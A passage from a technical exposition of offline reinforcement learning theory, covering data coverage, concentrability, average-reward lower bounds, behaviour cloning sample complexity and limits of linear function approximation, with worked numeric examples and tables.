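This differs from the problem of unseen pairs because every pair here is in the dataset. From state 1, the optimal policy uses only the pair (1, stay), which makes up nearly half of the records, so the concentrability coefficient C* is 2.02. By that measure, the coverage is very good. But the pairs in state 2 were sampled too rarely to reveal an event of probability 1/10. With 50 records of each of these pairs instead of ten, the chance of missing the event would fall from 35% to 0.5%. If the logging policy had never tried "leave" in state 2, more records from it would not help.

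### Why tossing a coin is not enough

A learner that may randomise can avoid the problem in this example by taking each action with probability 1/2 in both states. It then leaves each state half as often as the policy that always chooses "leave", so the share of time spent in each state doesn't change and the average reward is still 0.99. Lee and colleagues use a related remedy for a learner with one long record in which the logging policy tries every action. They give every action in the learned policy at least a small probability, so that a bad choice can't trap the agent.

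Zurek and colleagues add more copies of "stay" to state 2 so that randomising fails too. If state 2 has A actions and only one is "leave", a learner that picks among them at random needs about AT steps to return to state 1, instead of 2T. It still leaves state 1 about once in 2m steps. Its average reward is therefore 2m/(2m + AT), which falls to 0.5 with 200 actions and approaches zero as A grows.

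The copies in the actual proof have a tiny chance of returning to state 1, so every policy has the same long-run average from both starting states. For m = 1,000 and T = 10, the construction has 4,848 actions. Its versions differ in which of two actions is safe in state 1 and which action leads back quickly from state 2.

The argument then has the same form as the one for unseen pairs, except that the data are identical across versions only when no move appears in them. In that case:

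- At least one of the two candidates for the safe action gets a probability of 1/2 or less in state 1, and for one of them this happens at least half the time. (The printed proof selects the wrong candidate here, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)
- The probabilities in state 2 add up to 1, so for some candidate for the way back, the learner gives it less than 4/A at least three quarters of the time.

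Both happen together at least a quarter of the time. When they do, in the version where those candidates are the right ones, the learned policy averages less than 1/2, while the optimal policy averages 1.

The result is Theorem 3.3 of the paper. For any T of at least 4, any m, and any δ up to e⁻⁹ (about 0.0001), there is a family of MDPs and a dataset design such that

- every pair (s, a) that the optimal policy uses has at least m × μ(s) + (T/6) × log(1/δ) records, and
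- every algorithm that returns a stationary policy is more than 1/2 from optimal with probability at least δ on some member of the family.

The second term in the record count is at least 1.5T, so even the transient pairs have records. The guaranteed failure probability is small, but it is a loose estimate. With m = 1,000, T = 10 and 15 records of each action in state 2, the construction gives a failure probability of about 0.8%.

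The theorem holds for any m, however large, but the hard MDP changes with m. In any fixed MDP, a learner with enough records of state 1 could identify which action leaves that state and then stay there. For a larger m, the hard MDP needs a rarer departure from state 1 and a number of actions that grows roughly in proportion to m/T. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that depends only on m and T and improves as m grows, but not learning from a growing dataset in a particular MDP.

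This is also why the result doesn't contradict earlier guarantees. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) lists two offline results that need data only on the state-action pairs an optimal policy would visit. Both apply to problems where each policy's average reward is the same from every starting state. Zurek and colleagues point out that these guarantees also depend on the worst behaviour of any policy, for example how long the slowest one takes to settle into its long-run pattern. In their hard problems that time grows with m, so the guarantees give no useful bound when m is large.

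### How much data is enough

A bounded amount of data on transient pairs, up to a logarithm, is sufficient. In Theorem 3.2, T is the policy hitting radius. This is the expected number of steps that the optimal policy takes to reach a central state from the worst starting state, with the central state chosen to make that number as small as possible. In the two-state example it is the same T as before. Suppose every pair (s, a) that the optimal policy uses has at least

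m × μ(s) + (a constant × T² × a logarithmic factor)

records. Then with high probability the loss in average reward is at most of order √(S × h/m), again up to a logarithmic factor. Here S is the number of states, and h, the bias span, is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state makes under the optimal policy. In the two-state example h is T, because an agent that starts in state 2 misses about T rewards of 1 before it gets to state 1.

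The first term requires more data on recurrent states as m grows. It is zero for transient states, so about T² records of each transient state-action pair are enough, no matter how small the loss must be. Quadrupling m halves the upper bound on the loss, and a second lower bound in the paper shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

The quadratic requirement comes from estimating how long the agent needs to get back to the central state. Each step of the optimal policy should bring the agent one step closer on average. With n records of a state-action pair, the estimate of that progress can be off by about T/√n, because the expected remaining time can be as long as T steps. Unless n is well above T², the error can be as large as the progress, and a learned model may greatly exaggerate the time needed to get back.

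The algorithm is again pessimistic. It uses a discount factor so close to 1 that the effective horizon equals the total number of records. Older penalties for uncertainty include a term proportional to the horizon, which would be enormous here, so Zurek and colleagues base theirs on the difference in value between the best and worst next states. With that change alone, raising the value of a rarely seen next state could increase the penalty by more than it increased the expected value, which would lower the action's estimated value. They avoid this by capping the highest values before they compute the penalty. The algorithm doesn't need to know T or h in advance.

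The theorem establishes how the data requirement grows, but its constants are far too large to guide the choice of sample size. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and a 95% guarantee, the printed constants require about 15 billion records of each state-action pair that the optimal policy uses.

The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of about T. For T = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound shows that about 100 records can be too few, while the upper bound requires about 10,000. The two-state example doesn't need T² records, since a few times T will almost certainly include a successful return. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that when every state-action pair has the same number of records, about D/ε² records per pair are enough to come within ε of the optimal average. D is the diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states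 that are hardest to connect. For a fixed ε, this number grows only linearly with D, but the result requires data on every action, including those that the optimal policy never takes. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether a linear amount is also enough when the data cover only the optimal policy's actions.

They acknowledge that their requirement can be hard to meet in practice. Records of an expert who starts and stays in a good state may contain nothing about how to recover from a bad one.

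### Why the discounted bound still holds

In both the lower bound for unseen pairs and the matching guarantee, the loss depends on how often the optimal policy uses those pairs. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 1 and follows the optimal policy never visits state 2, so the term for unknown pairs in MOReL's guarantee is zero. But the guarantee also has a term for errors in the estimated model, which grows with the square of the effective horizon.

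The table shows the effect for the policy that chooses "leave" in state 1 and "stay" in state 2, again with m = 1,000 and a start in state 1.

| Effective horizon | Optimal value | Value of this policy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

The share of value lost is roughly H/(H + m), where H is the effective horizon and m is the number of records. For a fixed m, this share goes to 1 as the horizon grows. A departure that happens once in 1,000 steps hardly matters to an agent that looks ten steps ahead, but over an endless run it is certain to happen and all the value is lost. The loss goes to zero as m grows if the discount factor is fixed, because a mistake too rare to show up in m records is also too rare to matter within the horizon.

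Zurek and colleagues note that taking γ to 1 in the usual discounted conditions gives the wrong requirement for average reward, because the limiting conditions only require the data to cover the stationary distribution. Xiao and colleagues prove that learning from passively collected data under average reward requires infinite data, which they attribute to the lack of a finite planning horizon.

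## How much stays unseen as the dataset grows?

The bounds above take the unseen set U as given. When a pair is missing only by accident, however, U depends on which records happened to be drawn, and its size can be averaged over datasets. Suppose again that each record's state-action pair is an independent draw from the data distribution μ. A dataset of n records misses the pair (s, a) with probability (1−μ(s, a))ⁿ, so the optimal policy's expected occupancy of unseen pairs is

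E[d*(U)] = Σ d*(s, a) × (1−μ(s, a))ⁿ

A deterministic optimal policy uses only one action in each state, so with S states the sum has at most S terms that are not zero. By the definition of C*, d*(s, a) is at most C* × μ(s, a). Each term is therefore at most C* × μ(1−μ)ⁿ. Since (1−μ)ⁿ is at most e^(−nμ), and μe^(−nμ) is largest at μ = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), the result is

E[d*(U)] ≤ S × C*/(e × n)

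where e is about 2.718. Pairs with a probability far above 1/n almost always appear in the data. Those with a probability far below 1/n are usually missing, but the optimal policy seldom needs them, because it uses them at most C* times as often as they occur in the data. The most harmful pairs are those with a probability of about 1/n.

With 100 states, C* = 2 and 10,000 records, the expected unseen occupancy is at most 200/27,183, or 0.0074. A pessimistic planner loses at most 2R/(1−γ)² per unit of unseen occupancy, which gives these limits for R = 1:

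| Records | Expected unseen occupancy, at most | Expected loss at γ = 0.9, at most | Expected loss at γ = 0.99, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0074 | 1.5 | 147 |
| 100,000 | 0.00074 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000074 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

The range of possible values has width 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, one record of a state-action pair is enough to determine its reward and next state, so the planner's total loss is at most the amount in the table. If either is random, estimation errors add to the loss.

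On any fixed problem with a finite C*, the loss from missing pairs eventually falls much faster than 1/n. In the clinic where one record in a thousand is of an acute patient on drug B, a learner that gives everyone A when this pair is missing has an expected loss of 1.8 × 0.999ⁿ. This is 1.09 for 500 records, 0.012 for 5,000 and less than 0.0001 for 10,000. The 1/n rate describes the worst problem for each n. That problem changes as the dataset grows because its rare pairs must have a probability of about 1/n.

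The optimal policy's occupancy of pairs that the logging policy never produces is a floor below which d*(U) cannot fall.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning from a deterministic expert isolates the loss caused by missing data. The learner sees the expert's actions but no rewards, and tries to do as well as the expert. Because the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what the expert does there, so a learner that copies the expert can go wrong only in states missing from the data.

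Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with N expert trajectories of H steps each and rewards between 0 and 1. The expert's policy may change from step to step, so seeing the expert's action in a state at step 5 does not reveal its action there at step 6. Their learner uses behaviour cloning, so it copies the expert's action wherever the data contain one and may do anything elsewhere.

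The data come from the expert, so the ratio between the expert's state distribution and the data distribution is 1 at every step. By the calculation above, the expert is in an unrecorded state at any given step with probability at most S/(eN), averaged over datasets. An episode therefore reaches an unrecorded state with probability at most SH/(eN). The learner behaves exactly like the expert until then, and can lose at most H afterwards. Its expected loss is at most

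S × H²/(e × N)

Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with a slightly larger constant, 4/9 instead of 1/e. They also show that a dataset is seldom much worse than average. For 100 states and 10,000 trajectories, the probability of encountering an unrecorded state at a given step averages at most 0.0037 and stays below 0.013 in at least 95% of datasets.

No learner can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. The proof uses a problem with one common state, S−2 rare states that each have probability 1/(N+1), and one absorbing bad state. The expert's action earns 1 and draws the next state afresh from the common and rare states. Every other action leads to the bad state, where all rewards are 0. At each step, N trajectories miss any particular rare state with probability at least 1/e, and a learner that reaches a missed state has to guess the expert's action.

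For example, suppose there are 100 rare states, two actions, 100 steps and 100,000 trajectories. At any given step, the learner is in an unrecorded state with probability about 0.00037, and it guesses wrong half the time. It makes a mistake in only 1.8% of episodes, but each mistake loses the reward for the rest of the episode, so the average loss is about 0.92 out of 100. As in the single-decision problem, one factor of the horizon comes from the number of chances to go wrong and the other from the reward lost afterwards.

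The H² factor remains even if the learner runs the N episodes itself and asks the expert what to do in each state. In this problem, any action that differs from the expert's leads to the bad state, where there is nothing more to learn. The learner can therefore do no better than follow the expert's advice at every step, which produces the same data as before.

### When the loss grows more slowly with the horizon

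Knowing the transition probabilities helps. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose loss is of order S × H^1.5/N, a factor of √H better. It splits the trajectories in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert reaches each state-action pair after passing through a state missing from the first. It then chooses its remaining actions to reproduce those frequencies as closely as possible, which requires being able to calculate where its own actions lead. Even so, every learner loses on the order of S × H/N in the worst case, because it remains unknown which actions the expert takes in unrecorded states and which actions earn reward.

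The dependence on H also changes if the expert uses the same policy at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert then has a loss of order H × log(number of candidate policies)/N. If the total reward of an episode also stays bounded as episodes get longer, the factor of H disappears.

For a finite set of states, this follows from a small change to the missing-data calculation. Let p be the probability that an expert's episode visits a given state at least once. All N trajectories miss that state with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so the probability that a new episode visits a state missing from the data is at most S/(eN). This bound has no factor of H because one visit to a state reveals the expert's action there for every step. Each such episode loses at most H, so the expected loss is at most S × H/(eN).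 With 102 states, 100 steps and 100,000 trajectories, this is below 0.04, compared with the 0.92 that a learner can lose when the expert's policy varies by step.

The improvement depends on the expert being deterministic. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert randomises, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with H², even for a policy that is the same at every step. It grows only linearly under a condition that roughly means the expert could recover from a wrong action with little loss of reward.

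### Missing pairs and noisy estimates

Most offline datasets contain more than one policy's choices, so the learner must also decide which recorded actions are better. It does so from averages of noisy records, whose errors shrink like 1/√n. The loss from missing pairs shrinks like 1/n. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains both. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ of at least 0.5, every learner's worst-case expected loss is at least of order

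S/((1−γ)²n) + √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³n))

as long as this is below the largest possible loss, 1/(1−γ). The first term comes from missing data. The second comes from noise and vanishes at C* = 1, where the data contain only the optimal policy's actions. The learner then has nothing to compare and only needs to copy.

The table gives both terms for 100 states and γ = 0.9, leaving out constant factors.

| Records | Missing data | Noise, C* = 1 | Noise, C* = 1.01 | Noise, C* = 2 |
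|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |

The noise term exceeds the other once n passes S/((1−γ)(C*−1)), which is 100,000 records for C* = 1.01 and 1,000 for C* = 2.

The missing-data term in this lower bound has no factor of C*, unlike the limit of S × C*/(en) on the unseen occupancy. The two are compatible because, when C* is at least 2, the noise term is at least as large, up to a constant, as the loss that the missing pairs could add. In a problem without noise, the factor of C* can matter.

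A 1/n rate requires at least two states. In a bandit, which has only one, the best action has a probability of at least 1/C* in the data, so the chance of missing it falls exponentially with n. With two states, one can have a probability as low as 1/n.

Copying the most common action is safe when C* is 1, but not when C* is slightly larger. Suppose that each episode is a single decision in one of two states, that the second state occurs in 24% of episodes, and that C* = 1.25. The data may then contain the right action for the second state in 19.2% of records, a wrong action for that state in 20%, and the right action for the first state in the remaining 60.8%. A learner that copies the majority is wrong in the second state however many records it has. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the learner loses an average of 0.24 per episode. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove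 that this kind of failure can happen for any C* strictly between 1 and 2.

Their pessimistic algorithm achieves the 1/n rate when C* is within about 1/n of 1, and a 1/√n rate for all C*, though with a worse dependence on the horizon than the lower bound. For C* in between, their guarantee contains √C* where the lower bound has √(C*−1). They conjecture that the algorithm achieves the rate with √(C*−1), and confirm this for one three-step example.

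### The number of records needed when C* is finite

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap in the horizon. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm comes within α of the optimum with on the order of

S × C*/((1−γ)³α²)

records, up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the lower bound given earlier. For episodes of H steps, the corresponding number is H⁴ × S × C*/α² individual records, or H³ × S × C*/α² episodes.

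Two changes to the earlier algorithm account for the improvement. Rashidinejad and colleagues divided the data into separate batches, one for each round of their calculation, while Li and colleagues use every record in every round. Li and colleagues also make the penalty depend on how much the estimated value varies among the possible next states, so a state-action pair gets a smaller penalty when those values are similar. Each change reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1/(1−γ).

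Some earlier algorithms had guarantees with the right rate, but only for very large datasets. With 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, the best of these guarantees became optimal only after about 2 trillion records, ignoring constants. By the formula above, getting within 10 points of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 100, takes on the order of 2 million records. The formula shows how the number of records grows, but it doesn't give a usable sample size, because the explicit constants in the paper are about 3 million for the upper bound and 1/25,000 for the lower bound.

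Both bounds also hold with a modified coefficient, which Li and colleagues call the clipped concentrability coefficient. It replaces d*(s, a) with 1/S wherever d*(s, a) is larger, so it never exceeds C*. If there are 100 states and the optimal policy spends 90% of its time on one state-action pair, that pair must make up 90% of the data for C* to be 1, but only 1% for the clipped coefficient to be 1. The rest of the data may then contain other actions, so a clipped coefficient of 1 does not remove the noise. For the same reason, this result does not settle the conjecture about values of C* near 1.

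The formula also lets us compare the loss from noise with the loss from missing pairs. Solving it for α gives a noise term of order √(S × C*/((1−γ)³n)), which is below the largest possible loss only if n exceeds S × C*/(1−γ). Above that same threshold, the upper bound on the loss from missing pairs, S × C*/((1−γ)²n), is smaller than the noise term. So poorly estimated pairs are a bigger problem than accidentally missing ones, unless C* is close to 1 or there is little noise.

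Noise matters less if the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some fixed gap. The number of episodes needed to reduce the loss to α then grows like 1/α instead of 1/α², so the loss after N episodes falls like 1/N. They prove that the loss cannot fall faster in general, because a state that occurs with probability about α is too rare for the learner to learn much about, and mistakes there reduce the value by on the order of α.

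A faster rate requires a limit on how rare the important pairs can be. Wang and colleagues show that if every pair an optimal policy uses appears at its step of a logged episode with probability at least P, then on the order of H³/(P × gap²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find an exactly optimal policy with high probability. Likewise, the loss in the clinic example falls exponentially once the probability of the rare pair is fixed.

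### The cost of choosing the logging policy in advance

All these sample sizes take C* as given. Someone who plans to collect data can choose the logging policy, and might hope to keep C* small by trying every action often. The exponential lower bound of Xiao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that this can fail badly even with the best logging policy. A learner may need on the order of

A^min(S−1, H)/α²

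episodes to come within α of the optimum, where A is the number of actions.

The hard problem is a chain of H states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all others lead to an absorbing state. At the end of the chain, the right action earns a noisy reward with a mean of either 2α or −2α. All other rewards are 0. To find out whether the end of the chain is worth reaching, the learner needs logged episodes that got there.

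Under any logging policy, each state has at least one action that the policy takes with probability at most 1/A. The hard problem makes that action the correct one in every state, so a logged episode follows the whole correct path with probability at most 1/Aᴴ. With 4 actions and 10 steps, uniform logging follows this path on average once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. The probability that none of a million episodes follows it is 0.39.

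One success is not enough because the reward is noisy. The problem has only 11 states, but the proof shows that when α = 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, every learner with fewer than about 21 million episodes has at least a 5% chance of falling short by 0.1 or more in one of the two versions.

Uniform logging is the best choice against this construction. If the logging policy instead takes one action with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, the right path can be as rare as one episode in 10 billion. Starting from a good policy doesn't help. In the chain, a policy that never reaches the end has a value of 0, which is within 2α of the optimum, but halving its loss still takes exponentially many episodes.

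Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound for uniform logging that multiplies A^min(H, S) by powers of A, S and the effective horizon. In the proof, they claim that, at every step, uniform logging visits each pair at least 1/A^S times as often as any other policy, where S is the number of states. This is false when a policy has to repeat an action in the same state. Suppose there are two states and four actions, and only one action keeps the agent in the first state. A policy that repeats this action is still there after ten steps. Uniform logging is still there with probability about one in a million, but the claim requires at least one in 16.

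The error affects the upper bound when the horizon is much longer than the number of states. Suppose the right action moves the agent along the chain with probability 1/100 and otherwise leaves it in place, while a wrong action still ends all progress. Uniform logging then gets past a state about once in 301 attempts instead of once in four. If the probability of moving on shrinks as the horizon grows, then with five or more such states the number of episodes needed grows faster than the printed bound allows. This problem was found by checking the proof, not taken from a published correction. It does not affect the lower bound, or the upper bound when the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

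Slow transitions of this kind also explain why no finite dataset is enough under average reward. In the proof, the last step of the chain succeeds with a small probability and otherwise returns the agent to the start. An agent following the optimal policy keeps trying and eventually succeeds, however small that probability is. But for any fixed number of records, the probability can be set so low that the data almost certainly contain no success.

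The number of samples needed grows exponentially because the data can reach each state only by following the logging policy. If a simulator could start from any chosen state-action pair, there would be only 44 pairs to sample (11 states times 4 actions), and the decisive one would come up once in 44 draws on average. Xiao and colleagues note that, in general, the number of samples needed is then polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the effective horizon.

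Adapting the logging policy during collection also avoids the need for exponentially many episodes. In the chain with 4 actions and 10 steps, a collector that records which actions failed needs at most three failed episodes to identify the right action in each of the first nine states. After at most 27 failures, it can reach the last state in every episode and try each action there as often as needed to account for the noise.

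## Does generalising from seen to unseen pairs remove the loss?

In the single-decision problem, records of one action at u provide no information about the other actions. In many real problems, records of some actions do provide information about others. If doctors have recorded how patients respond to 10 mg and 20 mg of a drug, they have some idea of what 15 mg would do, even though no record contains that dose.

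Suppose each decision stands alone and the reward of every pair is a weighted sum of two known features:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a)

The learner does not know the weights θ₁ and θ₂. If a logged pair with features (1, 1) has reward 0.3 and another with features (1, 2) has reward 0.5, the weights must be 0.1 and 0.2. An unseen pair with features (1, 4) therefore has reward 0.9. Two records determine the reward of every pair, however many there are, as long as neither logged feature vector is a multiple of the other. With d features, the learner needs d logged pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent.

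This is consistent with the lower bound, because the link makes the class of problems smaller. The proof relies on versions of the problem that have identical data but in which the same unseen action leads to different states. If transition probabilities are also linear in the features, and the features of an unseen action are a combination of those of logged pairs, then the logged transitions determine where that action leads, so it cannot lead to G in one version and to B in another.

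A link between seen and unseen pairs helps only if it is true. At the original clinic, a statistician might assume that a patient's condition and drug have separate effects that add up. This model has three weights, one for each condition and one for the switch from A to B, and the three logged pairs determine all of them. Drug B lowers a well patient's reward by 0.5 and leaves them well, so the model predicts that an acute patient on B earns −0.5 and stays acute. In fact, the patient earns 0 and gets well. A learner that uses the model gives everyone A and loses 1.8, as before, but now wrongly rates A as the best drug for acute patients.

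### Unseen pairs and unknown pairs

In Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee for MOReL, the lasting loss comes only from unknown pairs, which are those whose outcomes the algorithm cannot reliably predict. An unseen pair is not necessarily unknown. In the two-feature example, all but two pairs are unseen, but none is unknown.

The distinction between unseen and unknown pairs matters most when states are continuous, because hardly any new patient matches a recorded one exactly. The optimal policy's occupancy of unseen pairs is then close to 1 regardless of how much value is lost, but its occupancy of unknown pairs may be small.

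According to Kidambi and colleagues, nearby records and a good representation of the problem, such as one based on physics, both help to make a pair known. Neither guarantees this without some assumption about how pairs are related. The practical version of MOReL trains four neural networks on the same data and treats a pair as known if their predictions roughly agree. Agreement is evidence of accuracy, but the predictions can also agree and be wrong if the networks generalise in the same mistaken way.

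### From rewards to long-run values

In large problems, a learner often estimates long-run values instead of modelling every transition. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A function class is a set of candidates for Q*, such as all weighted sums of d known features, or all functions that a given neural network can represent. The class is realizable if it contains Q*.

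Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a realizable linear class is enough to recover Q* in one idealised case. Episodes last H steps, and at each step the learner knows the exact reward and transition probabilities of d pairs with linearly independent features. At the last step Q* is just the reward, so the d pairs determine the weights, and therefore the value of every state at that step. At each earlier step, the learner adds the reward of each of the d pairs to the average value of the next state, which gives Q* at those pairs and so determines the weights for that step.

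Working backwards in this way, we can determine Q* everywhere from dH pairs. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is 200 pairs, however many the problem has. The dataset therefore needs to cover the features rather than every pair. But the argument requires exact knowledge of the logged pairs and a last step to start from.

### Small errors can multiply

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the number of noisy records needed to estimate a policy's value can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the value function of every policy is linear in d known features and the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, least squares in a one-step problem would predict the reward of any pair with a squared error of order d/n after n records.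 With H steps, estimating a policy's value to within a constant can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records.

With d = 20 and H = 10, their construction has only 110 states: ten ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data contain every action in the ordinary states and nothing from the special ones, where episodes start. Two facts link the values:

- The features force the value of a special state to be √10, or about 3.2, times the value of taking action 1 in an ordinary state at the same step.
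- Action 1 in an ordinary state earns nothing before the last step and leads to the next special state.

Each step back from the end therefore multiplies the value by 3.2, or by about 100,000 over ten steps. At the last step, ordinary states earn 1 or −1 at random, and there are two possible cases: the mean is either 0 or 0.00001. The starting state is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Telling the two means apart takes on the order of 10 billion records of ordinary states. But a single record of the starting state would be enough, because its reward is 0 in one case and 0.68 in the other.

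The same problem makes it hard to choose a policy. If the first decision is between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this problem, a learner that cannot tell the two cases apart loses at least 0.25 in one of them.

### Bellman completeness

The errors multiply because the linear link holds for the true values but not for slightly wrong ones. A stronger assumption prevents this. For any candidate f, the Bellman operator T produces a new function:

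(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[the largest f(s′, a′) over actions a′]

For episodes of fixed length, γ is 1. Q* is the function that T leaves unchanged. A class is Bellman complete if it contains Tf for every f in the class, including incorrect candidates for Q*. Wang and colleagues use a version of this condition for a fixed policy, replacing the maximum over actions with that policy's action.

Suppose the learner in their example overestimates the value of the next special state by 0.1. The correct calculation adds the current special state's reward to that estimate, so its result is also 0.1 too high. But the special state is missing from the data, so the learner extrapolates from the ordinary states, and its estimate is 0.32 too high. Under completeness, the function class contains the result of the correct calculation, and regression on well-covered features approximates it at every state-action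 pair. If each regression adds an error of at most η, the total error after H steps is at most Hη.

Linear rewards and transitions guarantee completeness. If the reward is linear in φ(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the inner product of φ(s, a) with an unknown vector μ(s′), then Tf is linear in φ for any f. Such MDPs are called linear or low-rank. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, which measures how well the data cover the least covered direction. The number of records needed to evaluate a policy to a given accuracy is polynomial in d, H, 1/λ and the inverse of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to Chen and Jiang (2019). The number of records needed does not depend on the number of states, or on whether the records include the pairs that the policy uses.

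However, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function to a class can destroy its completeness. At the clinic, the class that contains only Q* is complete. Adding the function that is 0 everywhere keeps the class realizable, but completeness would then require infinitely many more functions, whose values for the pair (well, A) are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. A larger class normally only requires more data. But Mao and colleagues warn that if the addition breaks completeness, an algorithm that relies on completeness may have an error that more data do not reduce.

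Jiang and Xie remark that readers who know other areas of machine learning may be surprised that realizability is often insufficient. In ordinary prediction, a learner can compare a candidate's predictions with recorded answers. An offline reinforcement learning dataset contains rewards and next states but not long-run values, so the learner has to compare a candidate's value for one pair with the same candidate's values for the next state.

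### Problems without a last step

An infinite-horizon MDP has no final step at which values equal rewards. An exact linear relationship between values can therefore be useless for estimating the values of unseen pairs, even with unlimited data.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learner has to choose between "stop", which earns nothing from then on, and "enter", which leads to a state that pays 0.1θ at every step forever. That state is worth θ, so "enter" is worth 0.9θ. One feature represents all the values, equal to 0 for "stop", 0.9 for "enter" and 1 for the state inside. If the data contain both initial actions but nothing from inside, the only equation for θ is

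0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ

This is true for any θ. If θ may be 1 or −1, every learner loses at least 0.45 in one of the two cases, however many records it has.

Someone who could choose which pairs to log could log the state inside, but Zanette proved that with many features, even the best choice made in advance may not be enough. When a pair with features φ is followed by a pair with features φ′, the record constrains the weights only in the direction φ − γφ′. For any direction w in feature space, there is an MDP in which subtracting γφ′ cancels the information about w, unless φ lies in a small cap around w or −w. The dataset has to cover all the caps, because nobody knows in advance which w matters.

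Zanette's lower bound on the number of pairs is one divided by the fraction of the sphere that two opposite caps cover. For γ = 0.99, each cap has a radius of about 8 degrees, and the bound is 100 pairs with three features, about 6,700 with five and about 1.3 billion with eleven. Zanette summarises the bound for d features as roughly (1/(1−γ))ᵈ, but the exact expression grows more slowly, with an exponent of about d/2.

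The result holds even if every policy has a linear value function and the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities of each logged pair. With values scaled between −1 and 1, a learner with fewer pairs will, on some problem, fall short of the optimum by 1 or more at least half the time. More records of the same pairs would not help, because the learner already has all the information that unlimited records would provide.

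### Full coverage can still be too little

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that realizability can be insufficient even when the data cover every pair that any policy can reach. Their coverage condition, concentrability, bounds the ratio of any policy's distribution over pairs, at any step, to the data distribution. In their construction the bound is 16, and the function class contains only two functions, one of which is the value function of every policy. Even so, for some constant c, every learner with fewer than c × S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, loses a constant share of the range of values on some problem.

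Only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state that gives a known reward of about 3/8 at every later step. Action 2 leads to a random state from the reachable subset of a large set of intermediate states. No policy can reach the others. From a reachable intermediate state, the agent moves either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to Y, which gives 0. From an unreachable one, it would move to Z or Y.

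There are two families of problems:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of intermediate records that lead to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The records include nothing from Z and sample all intermediate states equally, so the intermediate records overall lead to X, Y and Z equally often in both families. The value function does not help identify the reachable states either, because all intermediate states within a family have the same value.

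To tell the families apart, a learner must find out which intermediate states follow action 2 and look at records that start from those states. With a million intermediate states and 100 records, the chance that any of them appears twice is less than 1%. Without such matches, the learner can only guess. At γ = 0.99, a wrong first action loses about 12 out of a range of 100, so every learner loses about 6 or more in one of the families.

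Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable intermediate states, the share of their records leading to X would be 1/4 in one family and 1/2 in the other, and a few dozen records would usually be enough to identify the family. The irrelevant records hide this difference. One record of Z would also identify the family, although no policy can reach Z.

The problem does not depend on impossible states. In a second construction, the data come from actual policies, but they over-represent states that are rarely visited. The number of records needed is then at least of order

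min(S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)))

where C is the bound on concentrability.

### A well-identified value function and a bad decision

Neither lower bound covers classes that are also Bellman complete. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* shows that adding Bellman completeness can still be insufficient when the data cover only the optimal policy. Its example uses a class of four functions, and the coverage coefficient C* is at most a small constant.

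An episode starts with a choice between "left" and "right". One of them earns 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in group L, and the other to a random state in group K. The groups are equally large, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. There is no choice in the middle states. All states in group K lead to the final state K, and all states in group L to the final state L. There the agent picks one of three last actions:

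| Final state | Reward for x | Reward for y | Reward for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 (or −2) | −2 (or 1) | 0 |
| L | 0 (or −2) | −2 (or 0) | 1 |

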